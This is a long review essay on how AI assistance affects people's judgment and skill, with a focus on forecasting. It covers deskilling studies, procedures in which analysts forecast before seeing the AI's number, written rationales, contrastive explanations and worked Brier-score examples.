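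People took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each, they judged four items alone and stated their confidence. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them if they were wrong, and judged the same items again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items people discussed. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from people accepting fabricated items as real. Their accuracy on real items didn't improve, which it should have if they had simply become more willing to believe everything. This suggests that they became worse at telling real items from fabricated ones, which in forecasting would mean worse resolution.

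The judgments people made at the start of each session are better evidence of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points between the first and last sessions, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People therefore showed no sign of learning to spot fabricated news, but the evidence that they lost skill is weak. Rani and colleagues think tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot could explain at least part of the larger decline.

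The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, which makes it hard to blame the AI for the decline, as Trattner (2026) notes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. People might have become bored, or later items might have been harder. Of the 105 people who began, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

In their written comments, 18 of the 67 people went from doubting the chatbot to believing that it had taught them something. Rani and colleagues see this as false confidence, but they measured the decline only for the whole group. They also sorted people by attitude loosely, quoting the same person's remarks to illustrate both growing scepticism towards the AI and growing dependence on it.

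### Longer use, experts and forecasts

None of these experiments followed people through months of regular AI use. The best evidence on longer use comes from studies that did not assign AI at random. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and compared how their results changed as they took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly exams fell by 20% within six months. The full loss on entrance exams appeared only after about two years.

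These students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. Still, the results suggest why AI might do more harm in ordinary life than in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. Students in that experiment spent about as much time learning with AI as without it, probably because they had little else to do in the laboratory. At home, students can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which studied a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years, also found that students spent less time on problems and learned less after ChatGPT arrived.

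The experiments also did not test experts on work they had already mastered. The programmers came closest, but they were learning a new library, Trio. An expert may need less practice to keep a skill than a beginner needs to acquire it, so we can't use the programmers' 15-point loss to estimate how much skill a superforecaster would lose.

None of them scored probabilistic forecasts, either. A learner can check the answer to a fractions problem at once, but a trainee forecaster may wait months to find out what happened, with or without AI. In the first few weeks of using AI, a trainee would therefore miss little practice in correcting errors. Not having to choose a reference class would probably matter sooner, because the trainee loses that practice on every question.

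Researchers could adapt the Good Judgment Project's training experiment to test directly whether seeing AI forecasts impairs learning. After the same hour of instruction, a random half of the trainees would practise on questions with an AI's forecast shown, and the other half would practise alone. Both groups would then forecast new questions without AI. Instruction improved Brier scores only modestly in the original tournament, so the researchers would probably need hundreds of trainees to detect the loss even if AI eliminated the whole benefit.

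## Making a forecast before seeing the AI's

An analyst who sees the AI's number first has little reason to choose a reference class or weigh the evidence. The simplest remedy is to have people record their own forecast before they see the AI's, a procedure called forecast-first. Experiments on similar procedures suggest that people who decide first follow AI advice less often, including when that advice is wrong. No study cited here has shown that forecast-first makes people better at forecasting without AI, and the closest experiment, on a different kind of judgment, found no learning benefit.

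### The procedure

1. The analyst researches the question and records a probability while the software hides the AI's forecast.
2. The software locks that number and shows the AI's forecast.
3. The analyst keeps the first number or revises it.
4. The office stores the first forecast, the AI's forecast and the revised forecast.
5. When the question resolves, the office scores all three and shows the analyst the results.

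Suppose an analyst is forecasting whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The bank has cut rates at about a quarter of its recent meetings and employment figures are weak, so the analyst records 35%. The analyst then sees the AI's forecast of 60% and settles on 50%. This moves the analyst's forecast 15 of the 25 points toward the AI's, a weight of advice of 0.6. The office can also use the combination formula to mix the AI's forecast with the analyst's first one. The last row of the table does this with a weight of 0.23 on the analyst's forecast.

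| Forecast | Probability of a cut | Brier score if the bank cuts | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's first | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| AI's | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Analyst's revised | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Formula | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Revising the 35% forecast will have helped the analyst if the bank cuts rates and hurt if it doesn't. One question can't show whether the analyst's revisions usually help, but several hundred could.

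Making a forecast before seeing the AI's might help in four ways. It could reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees, and the evidence is strongest for this benefit. It gives the office an independent forecast to combine with the AI's. It also gives analysts practice at reaching a number by themselves, and feedback on their own forecasts as well as the AI's.

### Following the AI less

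In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose the best replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw the suggestion at once. In three others, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to interrupt quick, automatic answers.

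| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people more sceptical of both good and bad suggestions. They followed wrong suggestions a quarter less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI, and their overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that they were right slightly less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time compared with 72%.

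The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first. A short delay might work just as well. But each person tried only two designs and saw only three wrong suggestions in each, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

People found the forcing designs more complex than the simpler ones. On average, they did not like the forcing designs significantly less, but people who did well when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. This could be a problem for an office that lets analysts choose their own software.

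Buçinca and colleagues report that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success at the whole task, including choosing a replacement, from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups gained about equally at finding the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so it isn't clear that forcing helps one group much more. People who enjoy hard thinking were also the only group that liked the forcing designs significantly less.

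Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders in *Who Goes First?*, asking 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first.

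Deciding first again made people less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who decided first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, they were right 90% of the time and the other group 91%, while the AI alone was right 94% of the time. With so few radiologists, chance could explain these differences in accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with lay people. Deciding first slightly improved predictions in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

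Studies of breast screening show how much an AI's answers can influence radiologists. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists assessed mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, then assessed them again six weeks later with an AI's marks and scores on the screen.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
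|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The radiologists moved towards the AI on both measures. This made them right about more women overall (610, up from 562), but they missed 39 cancers that they had detected without AI and found only 16 that they had previously missed. Because the session with AI always came second, something else might have changed between the two sessions. The study also did not test whether recording an answer immediately before seeing the AI's would have reduced the AI's influence.

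In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms that already carried marks from an AI or another radiologist. They left 201 of 394 false alarms in place. Their odds of correcting a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI than when it came from another radiologist, and they corrected more errors when they knew who had made the marks. Telling analysts that a number comes from an AI may therefore help a little. But every radiologist saw the marks from the start, so the study can't show how many of those false alarms they would have raised themselves.

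A shopping experiment from September 2026 suggests that analysts should do their research before they record a forecast. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues had 278 people rate Amazon products using only the product description. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews themselves, in random order, and rated the product again after each. The AI summary moved their ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

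Everyone in this experiment recorded a rating before seeing the AI summary, but the summary still had a large effect on people who had read no reviews. That may have been reasonable, since people with less evidence should change their views more when they get new evidence. But an analyst who records a forecast after reading only the question also has little evidence, so the AI's forecast may have a similarly large effect on them.

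### An independent forecast to combine

An analyst who hasn't seen the AI's forecast can't copy it, so the analyst's first forecast stays independent, which makes it useful when forecasts are combined.

Forecasting sites have a similar problem with the crowd's forecast. Metaculus hides it when a question first opens, so that the first few answers don't sway later ones. The delay protects only early forecasts, because later forecasters can see the crowd's number before giving their own. No experiment cited here compares the accuracy of Metaculus forecasts with and without this delay.

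In the Good Judgment Project, people working alone did better when they could see other forecasts, so permanently hiding a good forecast would make individual analysts less accurate. Under forecast-first, analysts can see it once they have given their own.

The office should keep an analyst's first forecast as well as the revision, because in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, showing language models the human forecast improved their accuracy less than averaging their forecasts with it. Analysts may revise more skilfully than those older models did, and the office can check whether they do if it stores both forecasts.

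An analyst's forecasts also become less independent of the AI's over time. A question may stay open for months, and once the analyst has seen the AI's forecast, they make every later update with that number in mind. An analyst who has read the AI's forecasts on related questions can also guess what it will give on the next one. Analysts can also ask a chatbot privately before recording their own forecast. An office that needs an independent view after a question has been open for a long time would do better to ask an analyst who hasn't worked on it.

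### Practice and feedback

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether deciding before seeing an AI's answer helps people learn. They asked 268 people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being high in fat, was relevant to one question in a first test, one in practice and one in a later test without AI.

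After some practice questions, people learned only whether they were right, and after others they also got a one-line explanation. In the AI version, people chose an answer, then saw the AI's recommendation with a similar explanation and could change their choice. The AI was always right, but they did not know that. The table shows how much people improved over the initial test, where 1 would mean getting every question right.

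| Practice question | Improvement in practice | Improvement on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Told right or wrong | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Told right or wrong, with explanation | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Decided first, then saw the AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The AI helped most during practice, but people learned no more from it than from being told "correct" or "not quite". They learned much more from simple explanations given after they answered. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation without thinking through the explanation, or paid more attention to feedback than to advice. In a separate experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before answering also learned no more than those told only whether they were right.

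This suggests that seeing that the AI disagrees is a poor substitute for forecasters seeing what happened. But the experiment tested nutrition facts, with one practice question per fact and a test within minutes. People who made their own forecasts first for a year would mostly be practicing a method, such as starting from a base rate, and repetition might matter more for learning a method than for learning facts.

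A mathematics experiment described in *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, gave a more encouraging result. Some participants tried practice problems before seeing the answer, and others saw the answer first. Those who tried first and then read an AI's explanation improved most on later test questions. This is evidence that trying a problem first can help people learn, but these participants then saw the correct answer, whereas forecasters see only another forecast and may wait months for the outcome.

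Showing people the evidence before the AI's answer may not be enough to teach them. Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 participants judged new claims without an AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first, and were estimated to have done slightly worse (p = 0.052).

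The evidence that personal feedback improves judgment is also mixed. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students practised diagnosis with AI advice. One group also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The students then diagnosed new cases alone.

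| Accuracy without AI | Advice only | Advice with the AI's confidence | Advice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that depended on a hidden rule | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Other cases | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

The feedback group did best on the hidden-rule cases, but the right answer to all of these was "positive". The students might have learned the rule, or they might have become more inclined to answer "positive". Their lower accuracy on the other cases makes the second explanation plausible. Similarly, a forecaster who raises every probability will look better on events that happen, even if they haven't learned to tell them apart from events that don't.

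The broader case for practice comes partly from experiments in which people learned less when AI did the work. One of those results, from the Turkish school experiment, is less certain than it first appeared. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed that experiment, using methods better suited to its 44 classrooms. The estimated exam loss among students with the plain chatbot stayed the same but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

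The results of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, are consistent with a benefit from practice. People who never asked for AI help improved substantially between tests before and after practice, while people who used AI did worse without it than they had with it. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who worked alone may have been more motivated or more able.

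The trainee experiment proposed in the previous section could answer this question for forecasting if it added a group that recorded a forecast on each practice question before seeing the AI's. If this group later forecast better without AI than trainees who always saw the AI's forecast first, that would be direct evidence that forecasting first builds skill.

### Time, token guesses and attachment

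In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, deciding first took no detectable extra time. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, perhaps because a radiologist has to examine the X-ray anyway. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, reading a mammogram took 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it. The difference is likely to be much larger in forecasting, where a person's research can take days. An office could limit the extra time by using forecast-first on one question in five. It should choose those questions at random, or analysts may pick the ones they already know well.

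Analysts who are short of time may also type in a careless number just to see the AI's. Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fluency Without Evidence*, studied two graduate courses in which students were supposed to state and defend a position before an AI questioned them about it. The chat records showed brief exchanges, and students followed the rule unevenly. Their scores for critical thinking and knowledge did not change. The study had only 20 consenting students and no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about whether the method works when people follow it, but it shows that a rule and a prompt don't guarantee a serious attempt.

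Token guesses may be more tempting in forecasting, because a number typed in five seconds looks the same as one that took a day. Analysts also know they can see the AI's answer with one click, whereas the Canadian weather forecasters in Project Phoenix worked without computer forecasts. Scoring the first forecasts separately would expose analysts who answer 50% every time. Analysts who copy last month's forecast are harder to catch, because that number may still be fairly good.

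People can also become attached to their own forecasts. The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They revised about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that people who predict first anchor on their own prediction when they interpret the AI's. If so, forecasting first partly replaces anchoring on the AI's forecast with anchoring on one's own.

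This attachment can make the final forecast worse than the AI's. In the earlier example, the AI's typical error is 0.10, the analyst's is 0.15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. If the analyst moves 40% of the way to the AI's forecast, the average squared error is 19% higher than if the office had used the AI's forecast unchanged. That adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score. But if the analyst's typical error is 0.25, the same adjustment adds about 0.018, which is a serious loss in a field where the best forecasters score about 0.10.

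### Letting a formula set the official forecast

An office can avoid most of this loss by using the analyst's first forecast for learning and letting a formula set the official one. The analyst can still revise after seeing the AI's forecast, but only for their own record. With the stronger analyst and the right weight in the formula, the official forecast's squared error is 13% lower than the AI's instead of 19% higher.

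The right weight for an analyst's forecast is hard to estimate, so the office can start at zero, which makes the AI's forecast the official one, and raise the weight only when the analyst's record justifies it. In this example, a weight of zero makes the Brier score about 0.0013 worse than the right weight would, so a trainee can practise on live questions with almost no effect on the office's accuracy.

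A formula can't detect that the AI has misread a deadline or missed this morning's news, so analysts need a way to report specific errors. Someone can then correct the AI's information and run the forecast again. If the office also lets analysts overrule the AI, it should record the formula's forecast alongside theirs and score both. Otherwise people will remember only the times they were right to intervene.

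The arrangement also gives the analyst less reason to try, since a forecast with a weight of zero changes nothing. Kovach and colleagues paid people partly for their first guesses, and an office could similarly base part of an analyst's bonus on the Brier score of their first forecasts. The bonus should reward a low average score rather than first place, because competing for first place encourages analysts to exaggerate.

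## Requiring written reasons

An analyst's first forecast of 35% could come from a careful count of past cases or from a hunch, and it may take hundreds of scored forecasts to tell which. If the analyst also writes down the reasons for it, colleagues can spot missing evidence, and the analyst can check the reasoning once the outcome is known. People are also less likely to change a machine's forecast on a whim if they have to explain the change. It is much less clear that writing reasons makes anyone a better forecaster.

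### Three decisions to explain

In the earlier interest-rate example, the analyst began at 35%, saw the AI's forecast of 60% and settled on 50%. The office could ask the analyst to explain the first number, the move towards the AI's forecast, or the decision to stop short of it.

| Reason for | Example | What a colleague can check |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's own forecast | The bank cut rates at 6 of its last 24 meetings, and unemployment is rising | Whether the count is right and the comparison is sensible |
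| Departing from the AI | The AI had not seen this morning's inflation figures | Whether the AI really lacked them |
| Accepting the AI's forecast | The AI looked only at meetings that followed a rise in unemployment | Whether it did, and how many there were |

Analysts get the most practice from explaining their own forecast, because they have to find a base rate and weigh evidence. Explaining why they departed from the AI's forecast mainly protects the final forecast. A reason for accepting the AI's forecast is the easiest to write without thinking, since "the AI has a better record" fits every question, though it may also be a good reason.

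If an office asks analysts for written reasons only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing is less work, and a tired analyst will agree for that reason. The office could avoid this by also asking for reasons on a random sample of the AI forecasts that analysts accept.

### Explaining changes to a statistical forecast

For decades, businesses have had staff adjust the sales forecasts that software produces from past sales. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted 75% of them on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because people made them only when they had solid information. Small adjustments made little difference and sometimes reduced accuracy. Excluding one retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction.

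Requiring people to give a reason for changing a statistical forecast can prevent many changes. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong et al., 2015) summarises an experiment that Paul Goodwin published in 2000, in which 48 people reviewed statistical sales forecasts. People with no special instructions changed 85% of the forecasts, and their revised forecasts had a median error of 10%. When people had to pick a reason from a list, they changed only 35%, and the median error was 3.6%.

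Most of the changes people gave up were therefore probably harmful, although these figures don't show how many helpful changes they also gave up. Armstrong and colleagues report that adjustments reduced accuracy by 2.8% in both cases, but the two errors are too different for both figures to be right. If adjustments did reduce accuracy in both cases, giving reasons limited the harm but did not make the adjustments useful. Picking a reason from a list takes little thought, so the extra step may have discouraged people more than the need to justify themselves did.

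Feedback alone may do much less than requiring written reasons. Armstrong and colleagues describe a study of managers who adjusted 99.7% of their sales forecasts for medicines. They still adjusted 98.4% after learning that their adjustments were doing harm.

Stricter rules can make forecasts less accurate. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on products with sales promotions, in which software restricted small adjustments. People made fewer unnecessary changes, but they also made fewer helpful ones, some of their changes became too large, and accuracy fell. If an office required a rationale only for changes of more than ten points, analysts might instead make changes that were too small, moving a forecast nine points to avoid writing one.

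Written reasons can also reveal that people are answering different questions. At the retailer, upward adjustments appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, while the software was predicting the most likely level, and nobody had written this down. In a separate survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four the researchers observed did so effectively.

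These results carry over only partly to AI forecasts of world events. Sales software often has no data on next month's promotion, so staff have an obvious reason to adjust its forecasts. But an AI that searches the news may already have found whatever the analyst wants to add. Armstrong and colleagues recommend telling people what information a model uses before they estimate the effect of something it left out. For an AI forecaster, that would mean giving analysts a list of its sources, but not its forecast, before they make their estimates.

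### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasters in a 2019 tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is a start towards a base rate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who write like the second forecaster are more accurate in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*.

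They trained software to recognise comparisons with past cases, and used another program to measure how much a rationale considered opposing views ("however") or added reasons for one side ("moreover"). They applied both to 27,507 rationales by 485 paid online workers and 69,263 from the Good Judgment Project. The table shows how strongly each feature of people's writing correlated with their accuracy.

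| Feature of the rationales | Online workers | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with past cases | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing opposing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Both features predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did. Among the online workers, giving many reasons on one side predicted accuracy no better than length did. But even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people, so a manager who judged analysts by their written rationales would often misjudge them.

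The correlations also don't show that making people write this way would improve their forecasts. Able forecasters may look up base rates and mention them afterwards. Training raised both accuracy and the use of comparisons, so the habit may help, but the training also taught several other things.

### Judging people by their reasoning or their results

An office that collects rationales has to decide whether to grade them. The Good Judgment Project tested this in the fourth year of its tournament. It gave 1,850 people the same training and randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on their reasoning, or on both equally. They could forecast up to 137 questions over ten months.

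Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful each rationale was and how well it applied the training. These forecasters could also change their own forecasts after reading a rationale. The table gives the Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, of each group's average forecast.

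| Judged on | Brier score | Rationales that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.140 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.150 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 10.6% |

People judged on their reasoning wrote more persuasive rationales but made worse forecasts than people judged on accuracy. The gap between individuals was smaller, about 0.01 on average, and appeared only on later questions, which suggests that people judged on accuracy learned more during the year. When readers did change their forecasts, they improved them 85% of the time, and by about as much whichever group had written the rationale.

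This experiment is more relevant to unaided skill than the business studies, because it followed people for months and they had no AI. But people judged on accuracy received a Brier score whenever a question resolved, while those judged on reasoning learned the outcomes but didn't get their Brier scores until the season ended. This delay could explain some of the gap. Every group could write rationales, so the experiment compared ways of grading people and did not test whether writing reasons helps.

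Grading people on their reasoning made them write more. Karvetski and colleagues report that, among trained people working alone, those graded this way wrote an average of 62 words per rationale, compared with 46 in the ordinary condition, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. However, their statistical model, which covers all four years, shows a small benefit from this kind of grading.

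People judged on both their accuracy and their written reasons were individually about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and they wrote more persuasively. An office whose analysts need to inform one another could reasonably grade both, but if it has to choose one, it should grade accuracy.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions about an AI's work makes people less likely to accept its mistakes. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

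Everyone first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and gave written feedback, which the researchers checked for the planted errors.

People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. People rated the combination of the two kinds of question as most helpful, although it did not significantly improve their performance.

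An appendix to the paper appears to contradict the main result. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives an accuracy of 33% for those who identified assumptions, 52% for those who answered no questions and 58% for those who answered "what if" questions. Both this order and the order of task difficulty are the reverse of those in the main results. The researchers may therefore have coded right answers as wrong in this analysis, in which case the accuracies would be 67%, 48% and 42%. Correcting the coding still wouldn't settle whether identifying assumptions beat answering no questions, because the appendix gives two conflicting tests of that comparison (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33).

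The groups may also have differed in patience. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group that identified assumptions. If more people gave up on the assumption questions, those who stayed may have been more careful to begin with.

An office could still apply the idea with little effort by asking analysts what an AI's forecast assumes before they accept it. For the rate cut, the answer might be that the AI counts an emergency cut between meetings as a "yes" when the question's terms exclude it. But the study did not later test people without AI, so it provides no evidence that answering such questions builds skill.

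### Reasons that don't explain the forecast

People can choose a number first and find reasons for it later. Fildes and Goodwin heard company forecasters attribute a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise. The same forecasters also explained why customers had not stocked up before the previous year's price rise. Someone who can explain either result this easily learns little from seeing which one happened.

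Ticking a box is especially weak evidence of how someone reached a forecast. When tournament volunteers labelled their own reasoning, the label for using comparison cases had a correlation of only 0.29 with what Karvetski and colleagues' software found in their written rationales, and it predicted accuracy less than half as well as the software's measure did (0.15 against 0.33). If analysts write their reasons before they see the AI's forecast, they can't work backwards from its number, but they can still work backwards from their own hunch.

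Writing reasons might also make people less willing to revise a first guess. An analyst who has just written a paragraph defending 35% may find it harder to move to 60%. The veterinary radiologists stuck to their first answers without writing any defence of them. Karvetski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who gave many reasons for one side were more confident and extreme, while those who weighed opposing views were less so. This suggests asking for the best evidence against a forecast as well as for it.

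Having to answer to others has mixed effects on judgment. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) points to conditions in which it improves calibration. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that it generally did not help on tasks where chance plays a large part, and sometimes made performance worse. An office could test whether writing reasons makes analysts more stubborn by requiring written reasons on a random half of its questions. It would be doing so if, for example, analysts moved only 40% of the way to the AI's forecast on those questions but 60% on the others. Comparing accuracy scores for the two halves would then show whether the stubbornness did any harm.

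The newest problem is that an AI can write the rationale. A language model can produce a base rate, two opposing considerations and a cautious conclusion for almost any forecast an analyst gives it. Such a rationale would probably score well on measures like Karvetski and colleagues', which were developed on human writing, but it would show nothing about what the analyst knows.

Having an AI tidy the prose is less of a problem, and an AI could usefully criticise a finished rationale, for example by suggesting a better comparison. A manager can't reliably tell from the text how an analyst used AI, so it would be better to pick a few forecasts at random and ask the analysts to explain them in conversation. An analyst who chose the reference class should be able to say which cases it includes and why.

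### A rationale that can be scored

A short form can make reasons specific enough to check. The 2019 online workers averaged 73 words per rationale, so it is realistic to ask for a few lines. The example entries below use invented figures. The analyst fills in all but the last before seeing the AI's forecast.

| Entry | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the central bank cut rates at its next meeting? |
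| Base rate | It cut at 6 of its last 24 meetings, or 25% |
| Main evidence for | Unemployment has risen for three months, which raises the forecast to 42% |
| Main evidence against | Inflation is above target, which lowers it to 35% |
| What would change the forecast | There is a 25% chance that Thursday's report puts inflation below 3%. If it does, 56%; if not, 28% |
| After seeing the AI's 60% | The AI used the 7 meetings that followed similar rises in unemployment, 4 of which brought a cut. This is a better comparison but a small one, so 50% |

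A colleague can count the 24 meetings again and check the arithmetic. The two forecasts that depend on the inflation report, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the current forecast. Here they do, since 0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 28% = 35%. If the analyst had written 56% and 35% instead, the report could only raise the forecast or leave it unchanged, so the current forecast should already have been about 40%.

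The form also gives the analyst feedback sooner. On Thursday, the office can score the 25% inflation forecast, which will have a Brier score of 0.56 if inflation is below 3% and 0.06 if it isn't. The office can also check whether the analyst then changes the rate forecast in the direction promised. On a question that stays open for months, several such forecasts would help the analyst learn much faster.

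No study cited here has tested this form, and analysts could fill it in as carelessly as any other. Its advantage over a free paragraph is that several of its entries can later be shown to be wrong. After fifty questions, an analyst might find that their base rates were sound but that they usually adjusted too much for recent news, and could then work on correcting that habit.

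## Hints, explanations and withheld answers

An AI that puts the chance of a rate cut at 60% could show the analyst that number, show only the evidence, point to the part of the question that needs the most thought, or show nothing. The table lists the options for the earlier interest-rate question, roughly from most help to least.

| Design | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% |
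| Answer with explanation | 60%, because 4 of the 7 meetings that followed similar rises in unemployment brought a cut |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | Many analysts would start from all 24 meetings and say 35%. Only 7 of those followed a similar rise in unemployment, and 4 of the 7 brought a cut, so 60% is better |
| Evidence without a forecast | All 24 meetings, with unemployment, inflation and the decision at each |
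| Flag | The choice of past meetings matters a lot here |
| Questions only | Which past meetings most resemble this one? |
| Silence | No forecast, because the AI is unsure |

Almost all the evidence on these designs comes from fields other than forecasting, much of it from chess, where software can score every move immediately.

### Explaining the answer

A bare answer can make people use their own knowledge less. The working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's history, which the AI had not seen. When radiologists worked without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable, but this pattern reversed when they saw the AI's prediction. This is worrying for an office that keeps analysts mainly because they know things the AI doesn't.

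Full answers may also have lasting effects on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

An explanation might help, but the usual kind lists everything in favour of the AI's answer, including what the person already knew. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that address a likely mistake instead. They asked 628 American adults to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants given the contrastive explanation read that many people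 would choose resistance training for her, and then why pilates was better for flexibility. The researchers predicted the common choice using a simple model trained on the answers of people who had worked without AI.

Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time. The final scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

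| Help during practice | Right during practice | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 30% | 32% |
| Answer with ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Answer contrasted with a random alternative | – | 41% |
| Person chose first, then saw the contrast | 57% | 43% |
| Answer contrasted with the likely mistake | 56% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's answer contrasted with the likely mistake later scored eight percentage points higher than those who saw an ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). The gain was less than half a question on a five-question test, but accuracy during practice did not fall significantly. Having people choose an answer first did not significantly change how much they learned from the contrast, and it made them feel less competent and less in control.

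The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable. The paper's test statistics imply that only 87 people remained in that group after exclusions, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the others. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20% during practice, but only from the groups with AI, which would make those groups look better.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce automation bias. People followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 59% of the time when they made their own choice first. In the earlier experiment with photographs of meals, people followed wrong suggestions less often when the design made them stop and think. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explaining why the AI's choice is better than the person's own may be especially persuasive, which is a problem when the AI is wrong.

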